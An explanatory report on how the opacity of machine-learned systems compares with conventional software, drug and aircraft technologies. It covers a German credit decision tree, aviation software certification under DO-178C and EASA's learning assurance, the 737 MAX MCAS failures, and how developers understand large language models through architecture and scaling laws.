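# The opacity of learned AI systems compared with other complex technologies, and public trust

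## What it means to understand a machine

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when it is hard to say why it does what it does, even for people with full access to it. The term applies mainly to systems produced by machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots. An engineer who builds a payroll program specifies what it should do and designs parts that do it. The developers of a language model write a training procedure and gather text, and the model's behaviour comes out of the training. They then learn what the model does largely by testing it, and some say openly that they do not fully understand it.

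How much the opacity of learned AI systems should worry people depends partly on which technologies they are compared with. Few passengers could read the software that helps fly their aircraft. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Physicists understand nuclear reactors rather well, but many people fear them. Public trust therefore depends on more than understanding, and the word "understanding" has several meanings.

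In this report, a system is specified if people wrote down its intended behaviour and can trace that behaviour to parts they designed. A system is learned if its behaviour comes from numbers or rules that a training procedure set automatically.

### One loan decision, made two ways

A bank has to decide whom to lend to. It could put its policy into three lines of code:

```
if missed_payments_last_year > 0: refuse
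else if monthly_repayment > 0.35 * monthly_income: refuse
else: approve
```

Anyone who can read these lines can predict what the program will do with a future applicant. They can trace a refusal to the line that produced it, and somebody at the bank chose the figure of 35 per cent and can defend or change it. Readers can also see some failures in advance, because the code makes no allowance for savings or for a missed payment that was the bank's own mistake. But nobody can tell from the code how many approved applicants will repay, so the bank needs records to find out, even though it wrote the rule itself.

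The other way is to start from the records. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a university course page, uses records of 1,000 past loans, 700 good and 300 bad, with 20 facts about each borrower. It splits the loans at random, half for training and half for testing. One of the methods it uses is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Software, rather than a person, chooses the questions. It tries the possible ways of dividing the training loans, keeps the one that best separates good from bad, and repeats this within each group.

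The first split in the resulting tree would not surprise a banker. It separates borrowers with money in their current account, of whom 14 per cent turned out to be bad risks, from those with no balance or no account, of whom 42 per cent did. A rule lower down is stranger. It applies to borrowers with no balance, no recorded savings, a loan of 13 months or more and a purpose filed under "other". The tree classifies those who have lived at their address for at least a year as bad risks, and those who moved in more recently as good ones. It is hard to imagine a loan officer writing that rule, which is based on seven people, five of whom repaid. The course then prunes the tree to remove branches that add little, but this branch remains.

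The tree is small enough that anyone can follow its branches to find out how it will class a new applicant. Explaining why it classed someone as a good risk is harder. One can name the branch, but nobody had a reason for giving that branch a good rating. It has one only because five out of seven such people paid, which may reflect a real pattern or luck.

Knowing when the tree will fail is harder still. The course assumes that a good loan earns 35 per cent over five years and a bad one loses everything. On those terms, lending to all 1,000 applicants would lose 5.5 per cent of the money (0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 = −0.055), while lending by the tree makes a profit. That profit figure does not apply to a real bank, where far fewer borrowers default. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of these data, dates the loans to 1973–1975 and reports that the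 sample heavily over-represents bad ones. The sample also includes only loans that a bank made, so it contains no information about applicants the bank turned away. Inspecting the tree does not settle how well it generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs that differ from its training data.

A researcher can also misread a model because the data's documentation is wrong. According to the same UCI page, a widely used version of the German data came with "severe errors in the coding information", the key that translates code numbers into facts about borrowers. Software that divides loans by code number makes the same predictions whichever key a researcher has, but a researcher who read its branches with the wrong key would confidently give a false explanation of those predictions.

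### How training works

Decision trees grow by splitting data into groups, while neural networks, including language models, learn through many small corrections to numbers called weights. The arithmetic for a very small classifier is simple enough to do by hand.

Let a be 1 if the applicant has money in the account and 0 if not, and let t be the length of the loan in years. The classifier computes a score, s = w₁a + w₂t + b, and turns it into an estimated probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b all start at zero, so the initial estimate for every applicant is 50 per cent.

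One past loan had no balance, ran for three years and was not repaid. The prediction was 0.5 and the right answer was 0, so the error is 0.5. The procedure changes each number by a small fraction of the error, here a tenth, multiplied by the input that the number applies to. This makes w₂ equal to −0.15 and b equal to −0.05, while w₁ stays the same because a was 0. The estimate for the same loan is now about 38 per cent, which is closer to the right answer. The next loan had a balance, ran for one year and was repaid. The current weights give it 45 per cent, which is too low, so the same correction raises all three numbers slightly. The procedure corrects the numbers in this way for each remaining loan, and can then start again from the first.

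*Linear regression*, part of Google's machine-learning course, describes the same loop: calculate the error (the "loss"), find the direction of change that reduces it, take a small step that way, and repeat. Its example predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight, and the error stops falling after about 1,000 repetitions. In a model this simple, the errors form a bowl with one lowest point, which the procedure always finds. The finished model is two numbers, from which a person can read that heavier cars go fewer miles per gallon, and at what rate.

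A neural network goes through the same loop with far more numbers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it as a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a threshold-like function. Developers don't have to explain any of these weights to train, test or adjust the network. After training, they try it on examples they had held back. They usually accept the network if it does well, and if it does badly they change settings such as the number of neurons or the size of the corrections and train it again.

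Reading the weights after training does not help much, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. As a result, nobody knows which patterns in the world the finished network encodes, a problem Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity. They use "learning opacity" for the failure to understand how the weights evolved during training. They attribute this to the sensitivity of training to the starting weights, to the order and content of the data, and to feedback, since each correction depends on the corrections before it. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples rather suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Researchers who study such effects can inspect every weight at every step of training, so lack of access does not explain why the effects are hard to understand.

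### Five kinds of understanding

A person who claims to understand a machine may mean any of these:

- The principle: the physical or mathematical laws by which it works at all. For both loan programs this is logic and arithmetic, and for a network also the calculus behind the corrections.
- The design: what people arranged, and for what purpose. The three-line rule is design all the way through. In a network people design the layers, the measure of error and the choice of data, and leave the weights to training.
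- The role of each part: what this line, valve or neuron contributes to the whole. Aviation authorities look for it in flight software under the name of traceability, the ability to follow each written requirement down to the part that carries it out, and back.
- The behaviour in use: what the machine does in the conditions it actually meets. Tests before release give some of this, and a track record, the measured results of real use, gives more.
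- The ways of failing: what makes it go wrong, how badly, and with how much warning.

A technology can have some of these without the others. For centuries, sailors used lemons against scurvy, knowing what the fruit did but not the principle behind it, according to an essay in Eurozine on the history of "black box" software. Aircraft builders in the early twentieth century had designs that flew before aerodynamic theory could fully explain them. Software can have the opposite gap. The principle of a computer is entirely clear and people chose every instruction, yet the behaviour of a big program in use regularly surprises its programmers.

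The role of each part is what we understand least about learned systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that when a deep network (one with many layers) does something unexpected, it is often unclear whether the cause is individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure, the data or some mixture. The paper also disputes the common complaint that the field is alchemy, since much of it rests on sound mathematics from statistics and optimisation. The complaint can still be fair about the parts, because this mathematics explains the general principle behind these systems rather than what each part does.

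People do not necessarily understand a machine better when it explains its own answers. The Eurozine essay describes software from 2016 that names the bird in a photograph and adds a sentence about its yellow body and black cheek patch. One program identifies the bird, and a separate program then picks a description to suit the name. The sentence does not describe how the software identified the bird, although it reads as if it does.

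### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity, all of which can arise in the loan example. A bank may keep its rule secret, to protect its business or to stop applicants gaming it. It may publish the code, which most applicants will be unable to read. Or it may use a large network whose scale and the form of its "rules" prevent even the bank's own programmers from saying why it turned someone down. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for a lack of expertise, but neither does much about scale and form. Opacity in the strict sense therefore means a difficulty that persists under full access. Burrell wrote that someone who receives a classification rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it came about. Søgaard, in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, quotes the passage but adds that in one sense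 such networks are not opaque at all. Nothing in them need be hidden, since an engineer can print out every weight.

Expertise also depends on the task, so people can't always be ranked by how well they understand a system. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed out that an airline booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it all day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The clerks know how the system behaves in use, but modifying it requires knowing what each part does.

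Philosophers mostly start from a definition that Paul Humphreys developed with computer simulations in mind. In the version he settled on in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly, the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature the person is. The three-line rule is opaque in the ordinary sense to a customer who has never seen it, but the customer could understand it by reading the code. A simulation that runs through billions of steps is essentially opaque to every human being. Humphreys distinguished this from a big scientific project that no one person follows in full, because people did each piece of the project, whereas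 no group of people could in practice retrace the computation.

One weakness of the definition is that it seems to count a payroll program for a large country as opaque. Such a program takes more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, but people do not find its results mysterious. Humphreys could reply that the single steps are not "relevant" there, since he let relevance vary with the kind of process, but then the definition depends mostly on what "relevant" means. The philosopher Claus Beisbart proposed in 2021 to measure opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. On this account opacity comes in degrees, and one can compare a payroll program, a climate simulation and a neural network.

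### Large programs before machine learning

Complaints about incomprehensible software are much older than today's neural networks. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people might come to understand a machine's performance only long after it had finished its task. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1967) described programs that grow through patches by several people until the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He answered the old claim that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do by pointing out that "there isn't any one programmer."

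Five years later, his MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum thought the problem had arrived. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes the systems that picked targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon. Teams had built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the military used them. Decisions then rested on criteria "no one knows explicitly", and nobody could safely change those criteria because any large modification was likely to break the system. Smaller programs worried him too. The Eurozine essay reports that in 1987 he gave the example of a model of the world economy with some ten thousand lines of code. For comparison, the Firefox browser has about ten million.

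Much of the contrast between specified and learned systems is therefore one of degree. No one has the whole of a large program in mind, its makers cannot foresee everything it will do, and they fix it partly by trial and error. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber points out that physicists kept using certain simulations built on random sampling even though these were inscrutable in practice.

But part of the difference is one of kind. People wrote every line of the Pentagon systems that Weizenbaum said had "in a very real sense no authors", and they wrote each line for a purpose, in a language meant for people to read. An investigator with enough time can trace a wrong output back to the instruction that someone got wrong, whereas the same search in a neural network leads only to millions of multiplications that were all done correctly.

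Several philosophers make a similar distinction. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, attribute the opacity of simulations to complexity and that of deep learning to a different source. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this as meaning that nobody can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about, and that the network has also taken over modelling work people used to do. Someone who writes a climate simulation chooses equations for wind and heat and can say what each symbol stands for, whereas no one chose the representations in a trained network.

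### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. One can easily exist without the other. Applicants might trust the three-line rule because they can read it, even if it predicts repayment badly, and distrust a network with a better record. A survey can measure trust, but assessing trustworthiness requires evidence about the machine. Opacity limits some kinds of evidence, such as a check of each part against its purpose, more than others, such as a count of how often the machine was right.

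People also use systems they do not trust when they have no choice. According to the Eurozine essay, a customer can leave a bank whose software behaves stupidly, but a prisoner cannot choose the program that estimates their likelihood of reoffending. Staff who work with a system every day may have little more choice. Rosenberg saw that users who could not check a large system's output had to either redo the work themselves or accept the answer. Most accepted it, and so moved from reliance to what she called unjustified trust.

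For most technologies, trusting the device largely means trusting other people. Rosenberg opens with a passage from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that in a technological society everyone must take a great deal on faith, including that "other specialists know what they are doing". An airline passenger has no opinion about the flight software but does have some opinion, perhaps never put into words, about the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator, and assumes that someone among them understands the software.

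Weizenbaum worried about what happens when no such person exists. He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the son could then read the text, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree. He could not do this with the Pentagon's computer programs. A risk officer who vouches for the three-line rule can point to the policy behind each line. For a neural network, the officer can point to its results on the bank's past loans. Seeing the network's weights would not help an applicant who doubts that those loans resemble the one they are applying for.

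## Flight software and the attempt to certify learned parts

Airline passengers who know nothing about flight software assume that somebody else understands it, and aviation rules do much to ensure that somebody does. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has approved the design. Both agencies accept the software standard DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and whose European equivalent is ED-12C. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, the standard's central rule is that developers must connect everything the software does to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets each one.

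### One requirement, from aircraft to test

Thrust reversers turn an engine's thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing. If one opens in flight the pilots may lose control, as they did on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, when 223 people died. A simplified, invented version of the chain for this function looks like this:

- Aircraft function: slow the aircraft on the runway.
- System requirement: the reversers must not open unless the aircraft is on the ground.
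- High-level software requirement: give permission to open only when sensors on both main landing-gear legs report weight on the wheels and the pilot has moved the lever to reverse.
- Low-level software requirement: the exact inputs, their formats and how often to check them, in enough detail that a programmer can write the code without asking anything further.

The code itself is then one line:

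```
permit = (left_wheels_loaded and right_wheels_loaded) and lever_in_reverse
```

Engineers check this chain in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The least strict measure, statement coverage, requires only that every line has run, and one test is enough here. Decision coverage requires that the result has come out both true and false, which takes two tests, for instance one with all three inputs true and another with the lever out of reverse. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires proof that each input can change the result on its own. That takes four tests: one with all three inputs true, and three with only one input false, a different one each time.

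If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the two wheel sensors, both of the decision-coverage tests would still pass. The set of four tests would catch the mistake, because two of them put weight on only one leg, and the faulty code would then let the reversers open. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test has reached. Engineers then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

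None of this helps if the requirement is wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and rain, and one main leg touched down well before the other. The software followed its specification, which included a rule much like the one above, so the reversers and the spoilers (panels that help press the wheels onto the runway) stayed shut for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Investigators blamed the crew's decisions first, but they also cited the design.

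### How severity sets the level

Checking all flight software as strictly as the software that controls a thrust reverser would be very expensive, so engineers first list the ways each function could fail and judge how severe the worst effect would be. That judgment sets the software's assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
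| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major: much less safety margin, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly less margin or slightly more work | 26 | None |
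| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The higher levels also require someone other than the author to carry out more of the checks.

The levels set how much scrutiny software gets and do not correspond to failure rates. Regulators set numerical limits for whole systems (a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours), but no one can test a program for long enough to confirm such a rate. For software, regulators therefore rely on evidence of careful construction instead of a measurement. This evidence is persuasive largely because people can read what they are checking at every stage, from the requirements to the individual lines of code.

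### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has developed a system that uses a camera and a neural network to spot other aircraft in the sky. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company, uses this system as its worked example. Engineers can write the top-level requirements without difficulty, stating what the system is for, and how far away and how reliably it should detect another aircraft.

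The difficulty starts with the lower-level requirements, where somebody would have to state which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft. Nobody knows how to write that requirement, which is the main reason for using a network. Developers instead collect pictures, label the aircraft in them, and train the network's weights to reproduce the labels.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on this problem since 2019. Its first report, in 2021, was a statement of concerns. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' presentation to the FAA, summarizes the finding. People design conventional software for other people to read, and its source code traces to functional requirements, but with machine learning the low-level design "developed by the machine is not directly traceable to functional needs". In the reverser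 example, this would be like having the system requirement and the compiled program with nothing readable in between.

Measuring coverage stops being useful too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Coverage also cannot reveal an unwanted function. If the network had learned to recognise aircraft partly by the bright sky that usually surrounds them, that function would be stored in the same weights as everything else it had learned, and there would be no unused line of code to reveal it.

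Only the values of a network's weights resist tracing. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and engineers can trace and test it in the usual way. A network whose weights no longer change can also give the same answer to the same picture every time. The web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, describes AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but Bezzecchi and colleagues reject the idea that the outputs are random or unpredictable. Still, engineers can't work out from a requirement what the network will answer for a picture they have not tried.

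### Learning assurance

EASA's proposed replacement is learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, which previews possible rules but is not binding, defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and generalise and withstand disturbance well enough. EASA keeps requirements for the system as a whole, but below that level it moves scrutiny from the code to the data, training and tests.

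Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down one side and the matching checks up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. For a system like Daedalean's, the steps would be roughly as follows.

The team first defines the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as altitude, light, weather and the kinds of aircraft it should detect. It then writes requirements for the data. The pictures must represent the whole domain, the labels must be correct, and the team must keep separate sets for training, choosing between candidate models and the final test. Wrong labels matter for the same reason as the faulty key to the German loan records, and here they also corrupt what the system learns.

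After training, engineers test whether the network generalises, using pictures that played no part in development. Cima and colleagues warn that reusing this test too often makes it unreliable. If engineers try fifty networks on the same test pictures and keep the best, its score is partly luck, and it will probably do worse in flight. EASA also wants quantified bounds on how far performance could fall on new data. This is one of the hardest objectives to meet, and EASA acknowledged in 2024 that methods did not yet exist for meeting some of the demanding objectives at the highest levels of criticality.

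A network that does well on average may still change its answer when a picture gets slightly noisier, so the team also tests robustness by adding small disturbances and trying adverse and abnormal conditions. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then adapt it to run on the aircraft's limited hardware. They then have to repeat part of the work to show that the adapted network hasn't lost accuracy.

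Learned models still allow a kind of traceability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects records that connect each version of a model to its raw data, the preparation of that data and the training runs. After an incident, an investigator could establish which pictures the network had learned from, and might find that hardly any showed a glider against snow. The investigator could use these records to trace how the weights were produced, but not to determine what any of them does.

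The operating domain has to serve much of the purpose that requirements used to serve. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The essay explains that the developer shows that an output occurred within declared conditions instead of showing that it followed from a rule. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it essential to check, while the system is running, that its inputs resemble the data behind the performance claims.

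But a domain lists only the conditions that people thought to write down, so a picture can fall within the permitted altitude, light and weather and still be unlike anything in the training set. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds EASA's guidance on domains thin, particularly on how to define one for the whole system, derive a narrower one for the learned part, and keep the two connected. EASA doesn't claim that the method closes every gap. One of the four building blocks of its framework deals with the risk that remains when developers cannot open the "AI black box" far enough.

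Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different complaint from the FAA, which thinks the committee's draft dwells too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. It wants requirements, with evidence, on measurable properties of the finished model, including its expected error, the confidence one can place in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The objection seems fair. A good process earns confidence in conventional software because reviewers can read what it produces at each step, but a team could document its data and training impeccably and still get a poor network. However, most of the measurements the FAA wants are only as good as the data that engineers use to make them.

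### What the draft rules would let fly

The committee's standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to do for learned parts what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The model has to stop learning before it enters service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for anything stricter than level C.

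These limits exclude most of what people imagine when they hear that AI will fly aircraft. A network could not have sole charge of a function whose failure would be hazardous or might destroy the aircraft. No system could adapt to a particular aircraft or pilot in flight. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, is an obvious way to train a machine to manoeuvre, but it has to wait for a later issue. Systems that give warnings or advice could qualify, provided the crew can cope when the system is wrong.

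EASA's 2024 paper sets the same limit for aircraft and restricts unsupervised learning, which works without labelled answers, to level D. For air traffic control software, which has its own scale of levels, the committee's draft goes one level higher than EASA was prepared to accept. Aircraft designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component by backing it up with another, independent one. The 2024 paper does not let them get around the limits this way for items inside the learned part of a system.

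The reasoning behind the ceiling differs from the reasoning behind the levels in DO-178C. For conventional software, moving from level C to level A means examining more closely parts that people can already read. It is unclear what closer examination of a set of weights would involve, apart from more data and tighter statistics. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

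In one small project, Collins Aerospace built a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it complies with existing rules. The function is level D, because the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder, but it was easy in one respect. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing, so engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's. They couldn't check a network that recognises aircraft in photographs this way, because nobody has a formula for that task.

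The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also gives June 2027 as the expected date for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

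EASA's proposals now go further than its rules. The draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June, with comments due by 12 August, covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports a further proposal under which a system that demonstrably made flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Regulators have traditionally asked what happens when a component fails and given it no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under this proposal, demonstrated safety benefits could make up for some of the missing scrutiny.

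Pilots' representatives would resist any such trade. In *Navigating the Runway*, from Halldale's training magazine, the European Cockpit Association says that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as everything else on an aircraft. Read strictly, its position would rule out most neural networks, however well they performed.

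### The 737 MAX

A nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both planes, conventional flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Anyone who argues that specified systems deserve more trust than learned ones has to account for these crashes.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It did this if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used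 only one at a time. When a pilot countered MCAS with the switches on the control column, it stopped, waited five seconds, and started again if the reading was still high.

On the Indonesian aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Each activation followed the specification, so tests that checked the code against its requirements would have passed.

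The errors were made earlier, in the system's design and safety assessment. Boeing first designed MCAS to make small movements of the stabiliser during certain high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. Its engineers classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. The crews of the real flights also had to deal with a stall warning and disagreeing instruments.

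On the DO-178C scale, a major failure corresponds to level C, the highest level now proposed for neural networks. Such a limit protects passengers only if people judge the severity of a failure correctly. People at Boeing misjudged it for one system even though they could read every rule in it.

Few people outside the company could read those rules. When Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022. The FAA group did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS, although other FAA staff did, and it removed MCAS from its report on the aircraft. The pilots' manuals and training materials also omitted it, and most pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. An international panel of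 regulators that reviewed the certification concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

In Burrell's terms, the opacity of MCAS came from secrecy and disorganisation, and disclosure could remove it. Once investigators had the documents, they could say precisely what the software had done and why. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Each change corrects a specific fault in the original design. To fix a comparable fault in a neural network, developers would have to add training examples, retrain it, and then check whether anything else had changed. Even with the precise repair to MCAS, the 737 MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months, until November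 2020.

Traceability also failed at its intended task of ensuring that software meets its written requirements. In 2017, after deliveries had begun, Boeing's engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The requirement called for it on all of them, but the display software had tied it to an optional indicator that many airlines had not bought. Boeing deferred the correction to a later software update. The alert might not have saved either flight, but the software had been certified without meeting its requirement.

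The MAX crashes therefore weaken the claim that specifying a machine makes it safe. They still support a narrower claim, that when a specified machine fails, people with access to it can find the cause and correct it. Such corrections can protect passengers on later flights, but the MAX was corrected only after a second crash.

### What passengers did afterwards

Surveys during the grounding found that many passengers were reluctant to fly on the MAX. Barclays analysts surveyed 1,765 passengers in North America and Europe in the spring of 2019. Forty-four per cent said they would wait at least a year after the MAX returned before flying on it, and just over half said they would choose a different aircraft if the flights were otherwise the same. Boeing's own research late that year, which The New York Times obtained, found that 40 per cent of regular flyers were unwilling to fly on the MAX.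 By then passengers had heard about the concealment as well as the software, so the surveys do not show how much each contributed to their reluctance.

They also do not show how people would act when booking a flight. The best-known evidence on actual behaviour comes from a later accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to software. The travel site Kayak, which lets customers exclude particular aircraft from a search, reported that use of its 737 MAX filter rose fifteenfold from the month before. It did not publish the number of people using the filter, which may still have been small. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC later that month found that 71 per cent of American adults considered air travel very or somewhat safe. People seem to have distrusted one aircraft and its maker,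 while most still trusted the system that had certified it.

Airlines have had little visible trouble filling the 737 MAX. Ryanair, which flies well over 150 of them, carried 200 million passengers in the year to March 2025. Some of those passengers had presumably decided that the MAX was now safe. Others may not have known they were boarding one, because Boeing calls Ryanair's version the 737-8200, and the airline paints that number on the nose without the word MAX.

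## Large language models, known mainly by testing

The draft aviation standard confines a neural network to stated conditions and to functions whose failure would be no worse than "major". Nobody has set limits like these for a large language model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, offer the same model to people who want a letter drafted, a rash explained or a program written. They also let it run as an agent, which operates a computer to carry out a task with little supervision.

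Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own systems. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented. But developers do know a good deal about these systems, some of it very precisely.

### What developers know

Developers know the architecture of a large language model because they designed it. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. A block of neurons then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program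 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers in this calculation activations.

Developers also know the training procedure. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a huge amount of text, and the procedure corrects the weights after each batch of predictions, much as it did for the small loan classifier. Later stages include reinforcement learning. David Bau, a neural network researcher at Northeastern University, explains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that reinforcement learning strengthens connections when the model gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong. When there is no clearly right answer, another AI model usually scores the behaviour against the company's written principles.

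The company has a copy of every weight, too. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them, and some recent models have trillions.

Developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they make it larger. The error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50 per cent, the error is 0.69; if it gave 1 per cent, the error is 4.6. The average error over a long text is called the loss, and e raised to the power of the loss is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 7 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

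In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 remains however large N and D become, since no one can fully predict what a person will write next. For a model DeepMind already had, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of that size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, needs roughly the same computing and should reach 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller model and it did better, as predicted. Other researchers later corrected some of the constants, but the general pattern has held well enough for companies to plan around it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs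 that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, OpenAI more recently published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

### What the average leaves out

Loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so a fall from 1.99 to 1.94 might come from slightly better punctuation everywhere or from a large improvement in chemistry. The formula does not distinguish between the two.

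Small improvements can also add up to an apparently sudden ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will solve about 1 per cent of such problems (0.8^20). At 90 per cent it will solve 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of the surprising jumps in language models' abilities come from such all-or-nothing scoring. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but developers would still have to know how many steps a task takes and how reliably the next model will manage each to forecast one.

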